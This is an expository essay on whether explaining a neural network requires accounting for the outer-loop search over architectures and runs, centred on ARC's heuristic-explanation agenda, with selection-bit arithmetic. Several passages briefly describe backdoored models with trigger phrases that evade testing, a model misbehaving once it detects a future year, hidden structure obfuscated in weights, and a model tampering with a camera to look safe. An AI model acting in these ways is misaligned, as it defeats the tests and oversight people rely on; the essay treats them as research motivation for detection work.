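# Outer-loop search over architectures, hyperparameters and training procedures as a source of unexplained structure

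## Inner loops, outer loops and what counts as explaining a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Developers usually train many versions, with different designs and settings, and keep the ones that score best, so the network that reaches users is the product of a search over training runs as well as of its own run. Whether an explanation of the network has to include that search is unsettled, partly because people want several different things when they ask for an explanation.

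One small example is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained to pick the largest number from a list, which it does with high accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, supported the project and reviews it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Why does this network give the right answer?

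One explanation for why the network picks out the largest number is the values of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They started at random values, and gradient descent repeatedly nudged each one in the direction that reduced the error on a batch of examples, until the network could do the task. But gradient descent does not choose the architecture (how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect), the learning rate (the size of each nudge) or the data mixture (for example, how often the training lists contain two nearly equal numbers). These settings, which stay fixed while the parameters change, are called hyperparameters. Developers commonly choose them by training several versions and comparing the results, so a second explanation is that other versions did worse.

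The two replies correspond to two nested loops:

```
history = []
settings = first_guess()
repeat until the budget runs out:            # outer loop
    parameters = random_start(settings.architecture)
    repeat settings.steps times:             # inner loop
        batch = draw_examples(settings.data_mixture)
        step  = gradient(error, parameters, batch)
        parameters = parameters - settings.learning_rate * step
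    score = test(parameters)
    history.add(settings, parameters, score)
    settings = propose_next(history)
return the best-scoring entry in history
```

The inner loop is one training run. The outer loop is the process around it that compares many runs and uses the results to choose architectures, hyperparameters, training procedures or finished models. The line `propose_next` may stand for an algorithm or for a researcher relying on a chart and intuition.

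Suppose a researcher tries three learning rates and keeps the best, then tries three data mixtures at that learning rate, then two widths with the winning mixture. The search history is all eight runs, failures included, with their scores and the choices that the researcher made. The surviving lineage is the chain of three winners that leads to the final network. Nothing from the other five runs is physically present in that network, though they did affect it: the winning learning rate won only by comparison with two losers. In this example even the winners hand on nothing but their settings, since the parameters start afresh each time. (Some outer loops copy trained parameters from one candidate to the next as well.)

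### Mechanism and history

A mechanistic explanation describes how the internal structure of the finished system produces a behaviour. In the network that picks the largest number, for example, one layer might give larger numbers more weight, and the output might copy the number with the most weight. A historical explanation describes the process that produced that structure. For instance, the network has 64 units in each layer because the version with 32 scored lower.

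Neither can replace the other. Someone who fully understands the mechanism may still not know why the network has a second layer that contributes almost nothing; perhaps it helped at a learning rate that the researcher later abandoned. The full record of all eight runs is also not enough to predict what the network will do with a list that contains the same number twice.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasize mechanism. An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. It must also match the network's intermediate steps, not just its outputs. They class knowledge of how a network was trained with knowledge of its track record. Both are external reasons for trust, like reasons for believing an oracle,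 so on this view training history can support a prediction without explaining it.

They also argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. ARC drops this requirement and looks for explanations that a computer could use, whether or not any person could follow them. A network that no person can understand might therefore still have an explanation of the kind ARC seeks.

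### Three demands on an explanation

Somebody who wants a network explained may require that a short explanation exists, that somebody can find it with reasonable effort, or that a sceptic can check it without trusting whoever supplies it. An explanation can easily meet some of these demands and not others. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks readers to find the two prime factors of 35873023. A short answer exists, and anyone who receives it can check it with one multiplication. Finding the factors is harder, and for numbers of more than a few hundred digits the best known methods for ordinary computers are impractical.

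The network that picks the largest number shows how the demands conflict. Gross and colleagues wrote several formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The brute-force proof checks every possible input, which gives the tightest bound and takes the most steps. A very short proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Other proofs fall between these two and use some understanding of the network's structure to get a better bound for a given length. A sceptic can check any of them mechanically. ARC nevertheless thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour, and the bound loosens as these allowances add up.

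ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, a best guess that assumes there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For the same small network, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. However, newly discovered structure can overturn the conclusion. For example, an analysis showing that one neuron excites another assumes that no third neuron cancels the effect. An unreliable supplier could presumably exploit this by leaving the third neuron out, so a heuristic explanation offers less protection than a proof.

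ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation is short enough. The method adds two quantities, measured in bits: the surprise in the explanation itself (roughly, how many free choices it contains) and the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation. The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

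- With no explanation, that is like 256 coin flips landing the same way: 256 bits.
- Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs, costs 1 bit and brings the total down to about 107.
- Noticing also that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half costs 22 more bits. Since "X or not X" is always true, no surprise remains, and the total is 23.

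A lookup table also counts as a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Where the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Even a purely mechanistic account can therefore use a network's history to measure how much there is to explain. That measure would include the outer loop's choices, with each choice among N candidates contributing at most log₂ N bits of selection.

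The sharpest criticism of ARC's programme from people close to it concerns the computation needed to find an explanation. ARC plans to give an explanation-finding algorithm a fixed computing budget, with which it builds the explanation piece by piece. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the plan depends entirely on dividing this budget well among the pieces, and that this looks extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it.

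### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's reason for expecting a short explanation to exist comes from Gowers's paper, whose main example is the digits of π. A number is normal if each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody has proved that π is normal, or even ruled out that all its digits are 0s and 1s from some point on. Mathematicians are still confident that it is normal, and Gowers reconstructs their argument in two steps. First, if π were not normal, there would have to be some reason for the bias. Second, almost any reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits, but the 62.8 trillion digits computed by the time he wrote show no pattern.

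The first step rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The reason may be an informal argument that makes the fact unsurprising, rather than a proof. His best illustration is the number e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, less than a million-millionth away from a whole number. Number theory explains this with a series for the number that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms. Someone who didn't know the theory would have had no explanation, but would have been wrong to conclude that none existed.

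Gowers supports the principle with mathematical experience, and he limits it to statements that are sufficiently natural, which roughly means statements with few arbitrary constants. A trained network consists almost entirely of arbitrary-looking constants, so extending the principle from π to networks is a big step. ARC's researchers want to replace naturalness with the number of bits needed to specify a statement. A coincidence would then need an explanation only if it were far too unlikely to expect by luck among that many candidates. For example, ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 statements, and if each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck and need no explanation.

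Gowers also suggests that, on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to find the explanation. This would help anyone trying to explain networks, but it is a separate and more doubtful claim. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) compares his account with theorems from computational complexity about producing proofs, and argues that mathematical practice looks strange given these theorems.

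### A version for circuits

Eric Neyman set out a precise conjecture about reversible circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Every gate in a reversible circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so the computation can also run backwards. The circuits in the conjecture have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

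For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, P would be astonishing. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of producing such an output, so one expects 2^n hits. The chance of none at all is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits do have P. The circuit that flips every bit has it, for the plain reason that n zeros at the end become n ones.

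The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice, which serves as the explanation, and meets two conditions. For every circuit with P, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

Without the 99% clause, the claim would be much bolder, because it would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which a "no" has one. "Does this circuit have P?" is a coNP question, because a single offending input proves that the answer is "no", and it is as hard as any question in that class. If the program had to reject every circuit without P, accepted advice would be a short certificate that no offending input exists,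 so every coNP question would have short certificates for "yes" as well. The 99% clause allows the program to accept some circuits that lack P, so long as they have structure that could have led to it. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. Whether an input that ends in n zeros gives a hit then depends only on its middle n bits, which have 2^n possible settings. Each setting has a 2^(−n) chance of giving a hit, so the chance that none of them does, and the circuit therefore has P, rises to about 1/e. The program has to accept such circuits.

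The conjecture remains unproved, and Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC has tried small circuits and found that those with P have obvious structure, but this is little evidence about large ones. A proof or refutation may be a long way off. ARC expects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, since nothing in them rules out a circuit that has P by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, whose author also leans towards thinking the conjecture false, points out that refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP (here P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly), the most famous open problem in the field. The same post shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%, though the computation needed for checking may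 grow exponentially as it rises.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that short advice exists and that a program can check it, in a sense weaker than proof. It does not address how much computation it would take to find the advice. ARC has since shifted its agenda towards the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure.

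### Short programs and structure

One way to make "no short explanation" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a few lines of code can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so failing to find a short program never shows that none exists. The digits of π look random to anyone who does not know their source, and a network that nobody has explained yet may likewise have a short explanation.

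Sophistication is the length of the structured part of an object's shortest description, excluding the part that records accidental details. In an exact description of a scanned page covered in dust, for example, most of the bits record the position of each speck, and sophistication counts only those that describe the text. A long sequence of random coin flips has high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication. In a trained network, the equivalent of the dust would be any trace of the random starting values that has no effect on the task.

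Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise identify structure with compressibility, but they warn that compression alone is not understanding, and give a zip file as an example. A program that reruns the training is a more awkward example. The network that picks the largest number in a list can be trained on randomly generated lists, so a short program containing the generator, the training code and the random seed would reproduce every parameter exactly. The program is still short if it includes the outer loop. It compresses the network very well and gives a complete account of its history, but running it takes all the computation of the original search and returns only the same unexplained parameters. Low Kolmogorov complexity is therefore too weak a standard, because an efficient explanation also has to help with working out what the network does.

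Whether we can explain a network affects how much we can conclude from its test results. A computer can try every list of four whole numbers between 1 and 100, because there are only 100 million of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10^470 possible prompts of a hundred pieces each, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Extending a test result to the other prompts requires some reason to think that the same mechanism is at work there, which is why ARC wants explanations that could rule out dangerous behaviour in unforeseen situations. A network with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches on different behaviour, can score as well as a clean one on every test that omits the phrase, so an outer loop that selects on those scores cannot distinguish the two. If nobody can explain the structure of the network it returns, good scores show only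 how that network behaves under the test conditions.

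## The proposal to build the explanation while the search runs

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes building the explanation of a network during training, because a search that starts after training ends may take an unknown amount of time. An algorithm would follow the training and update the explanation whenever training changes the network. The explanation would then be ready when the network is, and producing it would take a comparable amount of computation. Christiano calls this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan.

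### The parallel-search argument

The argument assumes that somebody has formally defined "explanation" and written a program that checks candidates. Finding an explanation then becomes a search with a score that a computer can calculate, much like training. Christiano starts from the hope that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation of why it links the words "happy" and "smile" might need as many as 175 billion numbers. No person could read it, but the search for it would be no bigger than the search that produced GPT-3.

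For exhaustive search, this follows almost directly from counting candidates. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify a model, so the search has about a million candidates. If 20 bits can also specify the explanation, searching through all candidate explanations takes no longer than searching through the models, provided that checking an explanation takes no more compute than testing a model. The same is true of random guessing on average.

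A local search starts from one model, tries small random changes and keeps those that reduce the error. It never looks at most of the candidates, so comparing the total sizes does not prove the claim. Christiano says the claim must instead hold at each step: given a good enough explanation of the current model, a small change to the model should require no larger a change to the explanation. This could fail if changing a single parameter connected two parts of a network that had no effect until then. The explanation would then have to cover both parts at once, unless it had already included them while they were idle.

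Christiano does not analyse gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters at once, but he thinks an argument good enough for local search would very plausibly extend to gradient descent.

He also gives a counterexample to his own starting assumption. The game of life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, in which a cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The rules take about 200 bits to describe. Suppose a model simulates the game from a random start, and two patterns occur together more often than chance would allow. The reason might be gliders, small groups of live cells that travel across the grid. Gliders are not part of the rules. Some other correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to write down than the rules do. An explanation can be arbitrarily longer than the rules in this way.

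Christiano proposes counting the computation used to run the model as well as the computation used to find it. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if the simulation is big enough for them to emerge often, so an explaining algorithm that uses as much computation on random cells as the model does will encounter gliders about as soon as the model does. The 250-cell pattern is also less of a threat than it looks, because any particular arrangement of 250 cells appears in about one random patch in 10^75 and can therefore matter only if something smaller often grows into it.

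The repaired claim is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. Christiano calls this the key conjecture, and he claims only that it looks plausible and that ARC has found no clear counterexample. He adds that if it fails, there could be a deeper problem. A model might predict the results of both actions that keep people safe and actions that tamper with a camera so that people look safe. If no efficient search can find an explanation that separates the two, perhaps no efficient method can learn to tell them apart, even from perfectly labelled examples. This possibility makes the conjecture more important, but no more likely to be true.

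### The matching sampling principle

The argument depends on a definition of a good explanation, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since chosen a test that is easier to state. *Competing with sampling* (2025) defines an explanation as good if it helps a program estimate a network's average output at least as well as would running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

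ARC cares about averages because the probability of a disaster is the average of a score that is 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others. Sampling estimates this average poorly when disasters are rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Analyzing the network's structure can help. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, that each holds one time in a million, and that the analysis shows them to be independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives 10^(−18). This estimate needs about three million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take around 10^18.

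ARC requires the estimating program to be mechanistic, a word it has not managed to define formally. Roughly, the program may not assume that inputs it has not examined behave like those it has. Suppose a crude analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, and the program then tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic program has to answer 100/2^n, because it has found 100 ones and has no structural reason to expect more. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, which would let the program answer correctly.

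ARC uses the no-coincidence principle to argue that a program under this handicap could still keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. Since it is too large to be chance, something must cause it. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to give 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation can then list those ten bits, and the program can compute the 49% by trying their settings, even though the figure itself remains unexplained.

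To state the principle, ARC writes M for the architecture and θ for the parameters, so M_θ is one particular network. The network takes two inputs, a context c and a further input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over random x for a given c. The explanation is π, and the estimating program is G. A tolerance ε fixes the budget, because a sampler with that tolerance would run the network 1/ε² times. The matching sampling principle is then the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε:

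- G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x, also averaged over c. This is the error that sampling would give.
- G is mechanistic.

The context c is random so that π cannot just contain the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. There are too many possible averages for π to list, so it has to contain something that helps estimate all of them.

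This version guarantees only that π exists. For practical use ARC has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random bits s, the seed, into parameters. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, so it can follow everything T does, and turns it into an explanation:

```
training:     s → T → θ
explaining:   s → E → π        Time(E) ≤ constant × Time(T)
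estimating:   θ, π, c, ε → G → estimate of the average output
```

The conjecture is that every T has such an E, with the error now averaged over random seeds as well as random contexts. If the constant is 1, explaining a network takes as much computing time as training it. ARC calls this an alignment tax (the extra resources needed to make a system safe) of 100%, and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Without limits on the computing time of T and E, this version reduces to the first, since T can then find the worst possible parameters and E the most helpful explanation.

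### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons that have random weights. In these networks, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and the weights are the parameters on the connections. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output without running any inputs through the network. They describe the input distribution by its mean, variances, covariances and a limited number of higher-order correlations, then calculate how each layer changes these quantities, continuing through to the output.

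For a network of width n and a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a given accuracy, and their best algorithm needs n/ε², provided the required error is small enough. They proved this for activation functions (the rule by which each unit transforms its input) that are polynomials. Their experiments used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Their algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event in question became rarer. However, their method scales worse with depth than sampling. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms.

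The result is a weak test of the train-and-explain version, though. When the weights are random, T only draws random numbers, and ARC notes that E has no time for any interesting computation and π might as well be empty. The same is true of an earlier problem that ARC solved, estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes. These results show that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling when there is no learned structure, but they provide no evidence about whether an algorithm can build an explanation as fast as training builds structure.

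Training also undermines the method's assumption that higher-order correlations are small enough to drop. This holds in a wide random network, but training can produce weights for which those correlations matter most. ARC has a partial answer for one narrow case, a network with a random first layer, a very wide hidden layer and a second layer trained by gradient descent. The network's output is close to a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation would record the polynomial's coefficients in a suitable form, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. Turning the coefficients into an estimate requires summing an infinite series. In 2025 ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was extremely large compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

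In a discussion under his announcement *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says that ARC cannot yet meet its own standard of explanation for even the simplest networks that are trained throughout. He says that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone, and he doubts that any other approach in mechanistic interpretability can do it either.

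### Obfuscation, and why the explainer has to watch

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that an explainer needs to watch the training run, even if the finished parameters contain everything the network does. His reason is that the structure of finished code can be hidden. Most cryptographers, he writes, believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting any program so that an observer with a realistic amount of computing time can learn nothing from the new code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. A neural network is also a program, so if somebody obfuscated its weights in this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

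An obfuscated network could still have a short explanation, such as the original program together with a record of how somebody scrambled it. But obfuscation prevents anyone from finding that explanation by inspecting the resulting network. ARC therefore plans to note each new structure as training adds it to the weights, before anything can disguise it. No one has shown that gradient descent obfuscates networks by itself, but Winer's argument does not depend on this, because ARC wants a method that would also work on a network with something concealed in its weights.

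The plan works only if the explainer is present before the structure is hidden. Suppose an earlier run produced a network with hidden structure, and a later run starts from that network's parameters. An explainer that joins for the later run can follow every adjustment from then on, but the hidden structure is already in place when it starts.

Winer uses AlphaZero to illustrate what an explanation might look like. AlphaZero learned to play board games by playing against itself, without any training set. In principle, a very short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the whole network. But like any program that reruns training, it is too slow to serve as an efficient explanation. Winer tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs that starts with this one, each longer and faster than the last. An estimator could then use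 whichever parts of the series it had time for.

He calls this part of ARC's agenda half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. *Competing with sampling* had already raised the same doubt. It says that if training has enough time to find parameters with special structure, it is "unclear" whether an explaining process would have enough time to find the matching compression.

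### Which search counts as training

The train-and-explain version limits the compute E can use based on the compute T uses, so the limit depends on whether T stands for the final run, the surviving lineage or the whole search. ARC suggests thinking of T as the learning algorithm, for example gradient descent, and of s as the random starting values and the random choice of training data, which describes a single inner loop. But the formal statement allows T to be any algorithm that turns random bits into parameters, including a program that runs an entire outer loop and returns the winner. In one of ARC's own examples, T checks many random candidates for an unlucky one.

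ARC's statement leaves this open to interpretation. The comparison below is an independent analysis with invented figures, and ARC has not endorsed it. Suppose a developer searches in ten rounds. In each round it trains five candidates, all starting from the parameters of the previous round's winner, and each candidate takes 1 unit of computation. The whole search takes 50 units, including 1 for the final run and 10 for the surviving lineage, which consists of the ten winning runs. If "doubling the cost" means that E may use as much computation as T, the amount the developer needs depends on the reading as follows.

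| What T includes | Cost of T | Allowance for E | Search plus explanation | Increase in the total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final run | 1 | 1 | 51 | 2% |
| The surviving lineage | 10 | 10 | 60 | 20% |
| The whole search | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100% |

If T covers only the final run, explanation adds little to the developer's total work, but the explainer's job may be impossible. The last run started from parameters that nine earlier runs had shaped. An explainer with a budget of 1 unit would have to account for structure that took 10 units to build, most of it before the explainer started. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, raises a practical version of this problem. An AI company might tell ARC that it no longer trains models from scratch and only adds further training to a base model from an earlier year. He thinks ARC's position is that this could be fatal to the plan, and that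 ARC might have to ask the company to start again. If he is right, T has to include at least the surviving lineage wherever one run inherits parameters from another. Where runs pass on only their settings, this problem does not arise, because the final run builds all of its own parameters.

Taking T as the surviving lineage fits the idea of an explanation that grows along with the network, but nobody knows which of the five candidates belongs to the lineage until the round is over. The developer could run an explainer beside all five each time, but that takes 50 units, as much as explaining the whole search. The developer could use fewer units by recording the seeds and the order of the data, then later replaying the ten winning runs with an explainer attached. The replay takes 10 units and the explanation another 10, which brings the total to 70, an increase of 40%.

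The lineage also leaves out the competition. ARC's error bound is an average over random seeds, so it does not automatically cover a network selected for winning a contest. The network may have won because of some quirk that the explanation does not cover. Choosing one of five candidates can multiply the expected squared error by at most five, because squared errors are never negative and the winner's error is therefore at most the sum of all five. Over ten rounds, the maximum factor is 5^10, or nearly ten million. The real effect could be far smaller, and there would be none if the contest had nothing to do with the estimator's errors.

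If T is the whole search, this gap closes. The seed then includes the random bits of all 50 runs, the selection is one of the steps in T, and the average is over networks that the search selected. The explainer also gets the largest allowance, so this version of the conjecture is the easiest to satisfy, but using it takes the most resources. But if researchers made some of the choices by looking at charts, T is an algorithm only if somebody writes those choices into it as fixed instructions.

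Strictly, the conjecture covers all of these cases, since it applies to every T. Its most demanding consequence is for the final run, but even there some of the work is not counted. The conjecture is that for each T some suitable E exists, and the time limit applies to running E, not to inventing it. If an outer loop uses 49 units to discover an unusual training procedure, somebody may tailor E to that procedure without that work counting toward the limit. ARC also allows a different estimator G for each architecture, although it discusses a bolder variant in which one estimator would handle any program.

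Christiano does count this design work in at least one case. Asked about chess programs, he says that gradient descent would learn the explanation of a neural network, but people would have to write part of the explanation of a hand-coded program. He conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program. The same principle would presumably apply to an architecture or training procedure that researchers designed. He also acknowledges that the outer loop can shape behaviour. In a footnote to his discussion of how gradient descent might cause a model to drift into ambitious long-term goals, he adds that "grad student descent", in which researchers keep adjusting their methods until something seems to work better, could do it too.

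### Matolcsi's objections and the odds

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the agenda. His greatest worry is about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occur together in its training data. The full reason they do lies in world history, outside the network, so an explanation of the network should accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, someone could also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, which would make the explanation useless for safety. He did not see how ARC could decide which regularities to accept as brute facts.

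In another of Matolcsi's examples, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity connects these facts. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But if the explainer earns a higher score for finding the connection, it could spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which training never had to find. The computation it needed would then have no fixed relation to the computation used in training, and it might run out before it reached anything relevant to deception. This is one reason he thinks it is so hard to divide the explainer's budget well, a problem he calls capacity allocation.

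In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi's post. This was almost certainly Christiano, who returned that year and draws the same distinctions in his announcement. He concedes that the position Matolcsi described was worrying. At the time, ARC imagined treating facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" as inexplicable regularities, and it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should be any different. ARC has since decided that everything in a purely computational system needs explaining, and that brute facts enter only with data from the outside world. In chess, for example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a given network's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a number of games.

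The reply on capacity allocation is that the new plan hardly needs it. One explanation, about as large as the network, would cover all the structure the network has learned, so nobody would have to choose which behaviours to explain. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would work through more of them as its computing budget grew. Researchers would still have to choose which facts to learn from the data. The aim is to learn roughly the facts the network learned, by training on a similar prediction task, and to prefer simple facts to complicated ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

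That answers the objection about truthfulness, at least in outline. According to the reply, however, the agenda now looks much more ambitious, and the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. ARC no longer has to decide what to leave out, because it now aims to explain all the learned structure. The idea that it can do this with about as much compute as training is still the conjecture that Christiano started from. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

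Christiano now separates the plan into two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is much riskier: that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He puts this at "still less than 50-50". His evidence is the history of mathematics, where people working by hand have found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them. The analogy is encouraging, but in mathematics the same people usually do both jobs with the same tools. In machine learning an automated search finds the phenomena, and ARC still needs to invent an automated search that explains them.

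He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include applying its methods to models trained on real-world data. Matolcsi puts the chance at approximately zero. Individual methods at least have a clear test, since Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any that does not scale as well as training does. He also sees a significant probability that, if the whole approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

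## Choosing the best of many random draws

The simplest outer loop trains N networks that differ only in their random seed and keeps the one with the best score. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Because no candidate inherits anything from another, the outer loop contributes only the final choice, which puts a calculable upper limit on how much of the winning network the search can account for.

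### What one choice can add

Choosing the best of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N selection bits, because anyone who has the full list can identify the winner by its position, which takes log₂ N bits to write down. For a million candidates, the limit is 19.9 bits, regardless of how many parameters the networks have.

The same limit applies to probabilities. Choosing the best of N random candidates makes a property at most N times as likely, however the candidates are scored, which removes at most log₂ N bits of surprise. This is because the winner can have the property only if at least one candidate has it, and if each has it with probability p, the chance of that is at most Np. If a certain mechanism arises in one training run in 2^100, keeping the best of a million runs raises the chance only to about one in 2^80. So if the winner contains an elaborate mechanism, training could probably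 already produce it reasonably often, and most of the explanation lies in the inner loop.

How much better than average is the winner's score? If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that one draw lands more than z standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of N draws should be near the height that one draw in N reaches:

N · e^(−z²/2) ≈ 1, which gives z ≈ √(2 ln N).

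For N = 1,000,000 this is 5.26 standard deviations. The approximation drops some slowly changing factors, and the exact expected value is about 4.86. The approximation is much worse for small N. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 as the true figure for four draws, where the formula gives 1.67. Extra draws soon add very little. A trillion draws, a million times as many, would only raise the expected best from 4.86 to about 7.1.

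*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared the best of K seeds with the average seed on 1,965 real datasets, using random forests, which are classifiers that combine many randomised decision trees. The best seed's advantage in AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.012 with five seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. The paper fits a logarithmic curve to these gains, but they also match a normal distribution. Multiplying the exact expected maximum of K standard normal draws by a standard deviation of 0.0105 reproduces all five gains to three decimal places. Logistic regression, whose training reaches the same solution every time, gained nothing at any K.

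### A property that only the search explains

A cryptographic hash function is a fixed, public procedure that turns any input into a string of bits, often 256. The string looks random, and the designers intend that nobody can predict anything about it without doing the calculation. Each input has a 2^(−k) chance of producing a hash that begins with k zeros, so finding such an input takes about 2^k tries on average, while checking it takes only one hash calculation.

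The search history explains why this input has such an unusual hash. Somebody tried about 2^k inputs and kept this one. Tracing every step of the hash function would describe the mechanism completely, but it would only repeat the calculation and give no reason to have expected the zeros. Nothing known about the input's structure accounts for them either. The zeros carry k bits of surprise and the search supplied about k bits of selection, so by ARC's surprise accounting there is nothing left to explain. The result is also consistent with the no-coincidence principle, because one success in 2^k tries is what we would expect by chance.

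The word "known" matters here because nobody has proved that common hash functions lack a hidden pattern that would lead to such inputs quickly. The inputs may therefore have an explanation that nobody has found.

Bitcoin mining is a very large search of this kind. Computers called miners gather recent transactions into a block, then keep changing a number in the block until its hash falls below a threshold. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the network raised its difficulty to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, which corresponds to 1,038.6 billion billion hashes per second if a block takes ten minutes. Each block takes about 6.2 × 10^23 hashes, or 2^79, and a successful hash begins with at least 79 binary zeros. The search yields about 79 selection bits per block, which would fit into ten characters of plain text.

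The zeros at the start of a Bitcoin block's hash are also evidence that the search took place, since nobody knows a faster way to get them. This is why Bitcoin's users can trust a block from a stranger. A neural network chosen from many candidates usually contains no similar evidence of the search.

### Unlucky parameters

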